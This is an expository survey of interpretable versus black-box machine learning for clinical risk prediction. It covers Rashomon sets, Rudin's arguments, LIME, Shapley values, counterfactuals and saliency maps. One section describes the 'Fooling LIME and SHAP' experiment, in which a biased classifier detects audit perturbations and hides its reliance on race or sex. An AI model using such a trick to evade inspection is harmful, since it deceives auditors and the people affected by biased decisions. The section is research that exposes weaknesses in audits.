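In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had invented the random forest, described how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman also thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, which he called the Occam dilemma. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped develop the rule lists for stroke, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

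The argument rests on the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, call it the true Rashomon set. With e as the tolerance, it is

R(e) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + e}

If the best model, f\*, errs on 10% of patients and e is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 11%. Suppose one of these models, g, is interpretable. Its error is at most L(f\*) + e, and the best interpretable model, g\*, is at least as good as g. The increase in error from requiring interpretability, L(g\*) − L(f\*), is therefore at most e.

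This proof does not show that such a g exists. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives two conditions under which one does. First, the set must be large enough to contain some good model together with every model whose outputs differ from it by at most a distance δ. Second, the interpretable models must be flexible enough that every model in F has one of them within δ of it. If both conditions hold, some interpretable model lies within δ of the good model and is therefore in the set.

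For example, a network's predicted risk of death might rise and fall slightly as age increases. An additive model with a smooth curve for age would give almost the same predictions, and it belongs to the set of near-best models if the accuracy lost by smoothing is within the tolerance. But if the best models depend on complex combinations of thousands of pixels, there may be no short rule list with similar accuracy. The set could then contain many networks but no model that a person can read.

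Nobody can calculate L exactly, so the 2019 paper defines the Rashomon set by the error on the training records. This makes the set measurable but weakens the guarantee, because a network that has memorised its training patients also belongs to it. Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check. If several different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, a large Rashomon set may be the reason, and the harder search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. This is only a hint, because opaque models can score alike even when no interpretable model matches them.

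They also fitted increasingly deep decision trees or increasingly complex polynomials to 52 public data sets. On all 52, the training error fell at first and then stayed roughly level as the models grew. Extra complexity therefore stopped helping at some point, but by then the model could already be too complex for a person to read.

A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that equally accurate models can disagree about individual patients. Two models that each err on 10% of patients can disagree about as many as 20% of them. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one may therefore misjudge different patients, and a doctor may get different reasons for the same 30% risk estimate from two readable models in the set. Breiman cited this multiplicity of good models against statisticians who claimed to have found nature's mechanism because their model fitted the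 data.

### Why noise favours simple models

Rashomon sets tend to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the recorded features don't determine them. Two pneumonia patients may have the same values for all 46 features even though one dies and the other recovers. No model that uses only those features can predict both outcomes correctly.

Semenova and colleagues study a simple kind of noise, in which each outcome flips with a probability ρ below one half. A prediction then counts as wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right before and the outcome flipped. An error of L becomes

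L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

If ρ is 0.2, a model that erred on 5% of patients now errs on 23%, and one that erred on 10% now errs on 26%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. More models therefore come within any fixed tolerance of the best one, and choosing one of them instead loses less accuracy.

The paper concentrates on another effect of noise, which works through the person building the model:

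1. Noise increases the variance of the error. For a model that errs on a share L of patients, the variance is L(1 − L), so in the example it rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the weaker model.
2. With more variance, performance on the training patients is a worse guide to performance on new ones.
3. The analyst sees this when testing the model on patients it did not train on, and switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree.
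4. Among the simpler models, a larger share is close to the best of its type, which improves the chances of finding one that is simpler still and about as good.

To illustrate the third step, the researchers added noise to four real data sets, and the tree depth that performed best in validation decreased. They support the fourth step with results from 19 data sets and a proof for decision trees under certain assumptions. They claim to have shown that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, not to have proved every step in general.

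This account fits risk prediction in medicine quite well, because much of what happens to a patient depends on things that no record contains. But how noisy a problem is also depends on which data the hospital collects. If it added the chest X-ray itself and hourly measurements to the 46 features, deaths that had looked random might become partly predictable, and a more complex model might use the new information in ways a short rule list could not.

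### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018) made the practical argument before much of this theory was available, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or urea. She writes that when the features of such data are well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between much simpler models and neural networks, boosted trees or random forests.

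She objects that the axes of DARPA's figure have no units. She also thinks it would be unfair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with deep learning from 2018. Her other objection is that the figure suggests running several algorithms once on fixed data, but in practice analysts look at the results, correct the data and try again. A readable model makes this easier, so interpretability can increase accuracy.

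Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and information about cables from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from showing readable models to the power engineers, whose comments helped the team find errors in the data. Caruana's team likewise found the missing measurements through the strange heart rate graph, though nobody reported a gain in accuracy in that case.

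She has three other comparisons. They vary in how much they prove.

- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.
- Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the same company under its earlier name, had reported a similar result in 2001. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same test data.
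- COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates.

The last comparison bears little on whether interpretability reduces accuracy. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. The result shows that a secret and complicated tool can be no better than three rules, but not how those rules would compare with the best opaque model.

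### Replies to Rudin

Breiman replied to Hoadley that the scorecard was an exception. Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data and cites further results on newer FICO data. But her examples are mostly projects she worked on or chose to discuss, and two of the comparisons come from credit scoring. Her statement that she has never met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box is based on her extensive experience rather than a survey.

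Much of the disagreement with Breiman is about which models count as simple. Rudin thinks he meant linear models and CART trees, which she agrees often lose accuracy. She counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including additive models and trees that a computer has optimised as a whole.

Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on which models count as readable. In the hospital-readmission results in Caruana's paper, there is no trade-off if the additive model counts, but that model has more than 4,000 terms, too many to fit on a sheet of paper. The rule lists for stroke were short enough to fit, but their AUC was about 0.02 lower than the random forest's.

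Another reply is that an accurate interpretable model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Rudin's preferred approach is to minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size is, for example, the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. Rudin's group has made progress on this. Its program found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute, and by 2025 she could report that programs find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes even for large data sets. She concedes that building such models still takes more effort and knowledge of the field than training a black box, and that many organisations have no one trained to do it. For a small hospital,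 then, the choice may be between an opaque model now and an equally accurate readable one after months of work.

Rudin makes a stronger claim in her 2025 essay than her earlier one, writing that neural networks have not made a dent on many noisy problems, and that they can't. The theory doesn't quite support "can't", because it shows only that a simple model will be about as good as a complex one under certain conditions, which have to be checked for each problem. The essay also offers no comparison with tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on a large number of tables and then applied to a new one. These are an obvious test of the claim, because training in advance could reduce the part of a flexible model's error that comes from a hospital having few patients of its own, and that part is what gives simple models their advantage.

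### Images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that complex networks dominate work on images and language. She attributes this to the low noise in these problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect, and small differences between models are real. There is also no short formula in terms of pixels that comes close to a good network. The digits in Bologna and Hayashi's experiment are a small example of both.

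Medical images are less clear-cut than pictures of chairs. An X-ray may show with near certainty whether a bone is fractured, but not whether the patient will be alive in a month. Radiologists also disagree about some findings, which makes the labels noisy. The advantage of opaque networks therefore probably depends on what a hospital wants to learn from an image, as well as on the data being images.

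Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The evidence from concept bottlenecks is less favourable. Both designs are only partly readable, so even if they matched the accuracy of standard networks, a fully readable model might not.

A network's higher accuracy on test images can also be misleading. Rudin cites researchers who found that their network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Such a clue may raise accuracy on images from the same hospitals without making the network any better at recognising disease. Some of the accuracy that an interpretable model appears to lose may come from clues like this.

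For text, the simplest readable model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It has trouble with a report containing "no pneumonia, but signs of heart failure", because "no" adds the same amount whichever disease it refers to. Developers can add phrases as features, but the list soon becomes too long to read. A hospital can instead use an opaque model to turn the report into a table of findings, then apply a readable model to the table. The doctor can check the findings against the report, which is often easier than checking a finding against an image.

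### What a small gap means for patients

How much a small AUC gap, such as 0.02, matters to a hospital depends on how many patients it affects. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease. An opaque model with a sensitivity of 90% would miss 50 cases, while a readable model with a sensitivity of 88% would miss 60. If both raise the same number of false alarms, choosing the readable model means missing ten more cases.

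Despite its extra misses, the readable model leaves the hospital no worse off if doctors catch at least ten more of its 60 misses, or one in six, than they would have caught with the opaque model. Whether explanations help doctors this much is an empirical question, and the experiments are covered in a later section.

It is also hard to tell whether a gap of this size is real. With 500 cases, each sensitivity has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. If the hospital tested the models on two separate groups of this size, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the gap. Testing both models on the same patients is more precise, especially if the models rarely disagree. But many published differences between models are smaller than 2 points. Rudin recalls that researchers in her field used to obtain tiny improvements by preparing the data slightly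 differently for some methods or by repeating experiments until they got the result they wanted.

Some apparent losses are also worth accepting. Correcting the asthma pattern, for example, would look like a loss of accuracy in the hospital's tests.

### What the horizontal axis would have to measure

Researchers can measure performance, even if they disagree about which units to use. The figure in the slides on DARPA's website (DARPA, 2025) has "prediction accuracy" on its vertical axis, which anyone can calculate. But there is no agreed unit for explainability, as Gunning and colleagues acknowledge.

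The easiest measure of interpretability is a model's size, such as its number of rules or terms. But Bologna and Hayashi cite work by Alex Freitas, who pointed out that fewer rules are not necessarily easier to understand and proposed counting the conditions a person has to read for a single prediction. The two measures can rank models differently. A tree with 1,000 branches is large, but its explanation for a patient is short if that patient's path has only five questions. Neither measure works for comparing a tree with a prototype network.

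A single point on the figure also can't represent a technique whose models vary in size. A decision tree can have five branches or five thousand, and both its accuracy and its readability change as it grows. Each technique would need a curve, and the curves might cross.

Researchers could measure interpretability more meaningfully by testing people. They could give a specific group of users, such as doctors who admit patients with pneumonia, a fixed amount of time with each model. They could then count how often the doctors correctly predict the model's output for new patients, or how many planted faults they find, much as the Oregon State researchers counted real flaws. Plotting those scores against accuracy on the same patients, with equal effort spent on building each model, would base the figure on data. The result would hold for those doctors and that task, and a regulator might need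 a different plot.

Rudin has proposed a simpler rule, under which any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions would at least have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The organisation would have to try those methods first, and critics could object if it had not tried hard.

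## Explaining a single prediction after the fact

If a hospital has compared the alternatives and still prefers a neural network for its pneumonia patients, it can try to explain the network's predictions one at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on records similar to one patient's. Shapley values divide the prediction among the patient's measurements. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the record that would change the prediction. All three methods run the network on altered copies of the patient's record, and many of their problems come from those copies.

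### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" in that it works for any model, because it only needs to run the model and record the output. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

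For the pneumonia patient with a 30% risk of death, LIME would work like this:

1. The program makes several thousand copies of the patient's record and adds random noise to the measurements. One copy might have slightly higher urea and a slower pulse.
2. It runs the network on every copy and notes the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the real patient x, namely π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.
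4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a few features. The weights in this linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation is

argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, g is a candidate linear model, and argmin means the g that gives the lowest total. L measures how badly g imitates the network near the patient:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

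The sum runs over all the copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for models with up to K features and to infinity for models with more, so the doctor sees a list of at most K features. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

The result depends on σ, which sets how far "near the patient" extends. Suppose the network adds 10 points of risk when urea exceeds 7, and the patient's urea is 12. Copies with urea between 10 and 14 all get the extra 10 points, so if nearly all the weight is on them, urea gets a weight of zero. With a larger σ, copies with urea below 7 also count, and urea gets a positive weight. Both results describe the network correctly at their own scale, but a doctor who doesn't see urea on the list may conclude that the network ignored it.

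Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If the network is highly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no linear model that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result, which would at least warn a doctor when the fit is poor.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to predictions under the name SHAP. The players are a patient's measurements, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

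The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the average risk the network would predict given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when feature i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

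Take a network with two inputs, urea and blood pressure. The predicted risk is 10% with nothing known, 18% if only the high urea is known, 14% if only the low blood pressure is known, and 30% with both. There are two possible orders:

- If urea comes first, it adds 8 points (from 10 to 18) and blood pressure adds 12 (from 18 to 30).
- If blood pressure comes first, it adds 4 points (from 10 to 14) and urea adds 16 (from 14 to 30).

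Averaging the two orders gives urea 12 points and blood pressure 8. The credits add up to 20, the difference between this patient and the average.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the theorem takes the values v(S) as given. A network can't run with inputs missing, so whoever computes v(S) has to choose how to fill them in.

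The following invented group of 680 patients shows how much depends on this:

| Urea | Blood pressure | Patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 50 | 30% |
| high | normal | 150 | 16.7% |
| normal | low | 18 | 7.3% |
| normal | normal | 462 | 5.8% |

To find the risk when only the low blood pressure is known, a program can take the urea value from a patient picked at random. Of all 680 patients, 29% have high urea, and the average prediction is 14%. The program can instead pick from only the 68 patients with low blood pressure. Of these, 74% have high urea, and the average prediction is 24%. When only the urea value is known, picking from patients with similar urea instead of from all patients raises the average prediction from 18% to 20%.

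With these new figures, urea gets 8 points and blood pressure gets 12, which reverses the explanation even though the network and the patient are the same.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by filling in the values of omitted features from similar patients. To simplify the calculation, they then assume that the features are independent, which amounts to filling in the values from random patients. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the choice between similar and random patients substantially affects the credit each feature receives.

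Random filling creates combinations of values that hardly any patient has, such as the urea of someone in kidney failure with the creatinine of a healthy person. Filling in from similar patients avoids this but can credit a measurement the network ignores. If the network used urea and ignored creatinine, high creatinine would still get credit, because patients who have it usually have high urea too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only random filling guarantees zero credit for an ignored input. A developer who wants to know what the network uses should therefore prefer random filling, and the software should show doctors which method it used.

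Exact calculation is also impractical for records with many features. With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets S, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression can estimate them if it drops the complexity penalty and uses different weights for the copies.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that people could use to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

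To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered record x′ that is close to the real record x and gives the desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d is the distance between the records. The program solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats this until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues measure distance as

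d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much feature k typically varies between people. A change of 10 in a feature that varies a lot therefore counts for less than a change of 10 in one that hardly varies. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

Without further constraints, the search for counterfactuals returns impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 but did not scale the distances, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the distances solved that problem. The corrected counterfactuals for Black students included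 a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

The researchers also tested the method on medical data. A network used eight measurements, including age and body mass index, to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage, and the researchers looked for the values that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. For one woman, it was a serum insulin level of 154.3 two hours after the start of the test. For another, it was a combination of insulin and glucose levels. The researchers kept every measurement within the range found in the data, but a combination of values could still be impossible.

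Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set out a more general version, which earlier researchers had developed, with two sets of constraints. The program looks for the cheapest change δ such that

f(x + δ) gives a different decision, x + δ is in P, and δ is in F

P contains the plausible records, for instance those that resemble real patients. F contains the feasible changes, which exclude lowering a patient's age. For the pneumonia patient, a hospital might hold age, sex and medical history constant, limit urea to values that occur in living patients, and require creatinine to fall when urea falls.

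The last type of constraint is the hardest to write, because someone has to know how the measurements depend on each other. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) gives the example of a counterfactual that advises someone to get a higher degree and become younger. It proposes generating several counterfactuals and discarding those that break known causal rules. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) describes a method that lets users require a value to stay the same, rise, fall or remain within a chosen distance of the patient's own.

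Even with good constraints, there is rarely only one counterfactual. A normal urea level might bring the patient's risk below the admission threshold, and so might higher blood pressure. The distance measure determines which ranks first, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

### How stable the explanations are

Because LIME's copies are random, running it twice on the same patient can give two different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, since copies far from the original record get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Di Martino and Delmastro, in their survey of methods for health data, also consider LIME's reduced stability a weakness and list several variants meant to correct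 it. One of them, DLIME, replaces the random copies with a cluster of real records similar to the patient's.

Suppose that with unlimited copies urea would get a weight of 6 and blood pressure 5, and that each estimate has a standard error of 2. Blood pressure would then get the larger weight in about 36% of runs. With a hundred times as many copies, the standard error would fall to 0.2 and the order would almost never change. More computing time can therefore remove most of the random variation. Using the same random numbers in every run makes the results identical, but it hides the error without reducing it.

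### How often methods disagree

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, and more computing does not remove the disagreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

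The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four methods that use the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input. They used enough samples to make random variation negligible.

- On court records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on loan records with 20 features.
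- On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the court records, the plain gradient agreed closely with its smoothed version, and two methods that multiply gradients by the inputs or by their distance from a baseline agreed closely with each other, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, while the second measures how much the input contributed to the output, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking.

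But users may not know which of these they want. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree on their predictions. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

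### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a dishonest supplier could pass an inspection. They built a program that combined a deliberately biased classifier, which used only a sensitive feature such as race, with a harmless classifier, which used an irrelevant feature. The program also had a detector trained to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP make. It sent real records to the biased classifier and everything else to the harmless one.

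The table gives the share of test cases in which the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important:

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | sex | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless classifier used two features, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The programs built to fool SHAP also lost some of their bias. They gave the same answer as the biased classifier on 75% to 91% of real records, while those built to fool LIME did so on all of them.

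Few hospitals will meet a supplier this dishonest, but the weakness behind the attack also affects explanations of networks built in good faith. These explanations depend partly on how the network responds to invented patient records. Training doesn't ensure sensible outputs for records unlike any real patient's, so an explanation may reflect behaviour that never affects anyone.

None of these experiments by Slack's and Krishna's groups used medical records, and researchers who apply the methods to patient data often test the explanations less thoroughly. Di Martino and Delmastro found several studies of health data that produced explanations without assessing them.

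### What Shapley values cannot reveal

Some limits remain even if the credits are calculated exactly and nobody is trying to cheat. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one patient, for example whether its predicted risk rises or falls with urea. They prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, relying on SHAP to answer this can't in general do better than random guessing. The proof covers every method that meets two conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature must be credited according to its own curve.

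When urea is a network's only input, it gets all the credit for the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average, because the credits must add up to that difference. If the predicted risk is 30% and the average is 10%, urea gets 20 points, whether the predicted risk is rising, falling or flat around the patient's urea level. So a positive credit does not mean that more urea would raise the prediction, and a credit of zero does not mean that urea has no effect.

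The same gap appears with two inputs in the invented group of 680 patients. The patient's high urea received 12 or 8 points of credit, depending on how the program filled in the unknown values. But if the doctor changes the urea in the record to normal, the predicted risk drops almost 23 points, from 30% to 7.3%.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on how survival compared between treated and untreated patients. That conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

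The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce some of the models it allows for. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report that such methods failed on average in experiments on eight standard data sets. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose weights the credits do reveal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) explains the difference by noting that, for a model with d features, SHAP supplies d equations in 2^d − 1 unknown averages, so what users learn from it depends on what they already know about the type of model.

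Later research has continued in this direction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses small models, including one with only two inputs, to argue that SHAP scores can mislead decision makers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to have a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The claim is plausible given how urea and creatinine share credit. But the paper says Bilodeau's theorem proves that two properties can't coexist, even though SHAP has both, so its account of what such proofs mean should be read with caution.

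Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A doctor who wonders how the model would respond if a patient's urea were normal needs only one run, with a normal value entered, and doesn't need a method for dividing credit among the inputs.

### What defenders can claim

Defenders can accept most of these results and reply that the methods answer narrower questions than users assume. For the patient with a 30% risk, the questions are:

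| Method | Question about the model | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which small changes to this record would move the estimate most? | Deciding whether a doubtful pulse reading is worth repeating |
| Shapley values | How do the 20 points between this patient and the average divide among the measurements? | Finding an unusual value that may be a typing error |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest permitted change that would bring the estimate below the threshold for admission? | Seeing how close the decision was |

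Defenders of these explanations can also point to their use in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. They also cite a medical data set in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An explanation that listed this number would expose the fault immediately, whereas accuracy figures would make the model look better than it was.

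*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes this modest view and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* calls for the field to abandon post hoc explanation, but even it accepts that the tools help with debugging. It objects to presenting them as explanations of opaque models. If the simpler model matched the network completely, the paper argues, the network would not be opaque, so any such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Rudin's preference for interpretable models rests partly on a similar argument. The paper's argument does not rule out every use of post hoc explanation, because a statement such as "with normal urea, the estimate would be 7.3%" is incomplete but exactly true of the model.

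Inspecting a model with LIME or SHAP can give a hospital grounds to reject it, but can't certify it. If an identification number appears at the top of the list of features, the developer has something definite to investigate and can confirm the problem by changing the number. If nothing suspicious appears, the model may still have a fault, as the experiments by Slack and colleagues demonstrate.

### Why none of them predicts the effect of treatment

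All three methods change the numbers in a record and observe how the network's output changes, so they don't show how a treatment would affect the patient. Dialysis would lower the patient's urea and probably the network's estimate, but it would not cure the pneumonia.

Karimi and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In their example, a bank grants a loan if a person's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short, and a counterfactual explanation gives $100,000 as the salary they need. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because savings rise to $28,000. The counterfactual salary was too high because it ignored the effect of salary on savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest record, using a causal model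 of how one feature affects the others.

A hospital could do the same with a causal model of how fluids affect blood pressure and urea. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build, but they thought such models might eventually help experts choose a treatment.

However, a different answer from the bank's program solves the loan applicant's problem, while a lower estimate from the network helps the pneumonia patient only if the treatment that produced it also makes death less likely. To know whether it does, the doctor needs evidence about the treatment itself, such as a clinical trial.

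## Explaining models that read medical images

A chest X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels gives a neural network four million inputs. A list scoring the importance of each one would be far too long to read, so explanations of image models are usually pictures. Some show the patterns the network responds to in general, and others mark the parts of one patient's image that most affected its output.

Most of these methods use backpropagation to compute a gradient, as training does. The gradient used in training shows how the error would change with each weight, while the one used for an explanation shows how the output would change with each pixel, with the weights held fixed.

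### A picture of what the network looks for

Activation maximization constructs the image that a network would most confidently classify as, say, pneumonia. In the version that Holzinger and colleagues present, the program solves

max over x: log p(ω | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here x is the image, ω is the class, p(ω | x) is the probability the network gives that class, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Their program starts from a blank image, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly to raise the score, and repeats. They used the raw score instead of the probability because the program could also raise the probability by lowering the scores of the other classes.

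The penalty largely determines how the picture looks. When the search ends, each pixel's value equals the gradient of log p(ω | x) with respect to that pixel, divided by 2λ. Pixels that hardly affect the probability therefore stay close to zero, which appears as grey. Holzinger and colleagues describe the results as mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns at strategic locations.

For a more natural picture, the program can replace the penalty with + log p(x), where p(x) is a second model's estimate of how probable the image is among real ones. By Bayes' rule, the search then finds the most probable image of the class, if both models are right. How well the second model fits real images makes a big difference:

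- Without a second model, the picture looks artificial.
- If the second model is too simple, for example because it only favours natural colours, the picture looks natural but is an improbable example of the class.
- If it is accurate, the picture is both natural and probable.
- If it has overfitted its data, the picture mainly shows what those data look like and reveals little about the class.

This scheme comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller's *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They consider a slightly too simple second model good enough for checking a network, but warn that an overfitted one could hide the network's faults. Suppose the pneumonia network relies on the word "portable" in the corner of the X-ray, like the network Rudin mentions. The picture might contain strokes that look like letters if no second model is used, but an overfitted one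 might make it look like an ordinary X-ray.

Montavon and colleagues also compared such pictures for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified all of them with full certainty, but only those made with the help of a second model were sharp and realistic. Their realism therefore came from the second model and is not evidence about the network.

A generated picture of typical pneumonia doesn't explain one patient's diagnosis. The program that generates it can be set to stay close to the patient's own X-ray, but the stricter this setting, the more the picture simply reproduces that X-ray. Heat maps instead mark which parts of the existing X-ray supported the diagnosis.

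### From the diagnosis back to the pixels

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues also describe, is the simplest way to make a heat map. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score S is roughly

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The program runs the X-ray through the network, backpropagates the score to the pixels once, and draws each pixel with brightness proportional to the absolute value of its gradient. A small change in grey level would change the score most at the brightest pixels.

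Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The map also measures only sensitivity, as Montavon and colleagues note. A white patch that decided the diagnosis could therefore be missing from the map, like urea in the LIME example, if small changes to the patch no longer affect the score.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last layer of filters instead of the pixels. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs.

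1. The program runs the X-ray through the network and keeps the feature maps A¹, A² and so on. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, each had 14 × 14 cells.
2. It computes the gradient of the pneumonia score y with respect to every cell, and averages the gradients over each map's Z cells. This gives the map a weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ.
3. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero: L = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …).
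4. It stretches the resulting grid over the X-ray.

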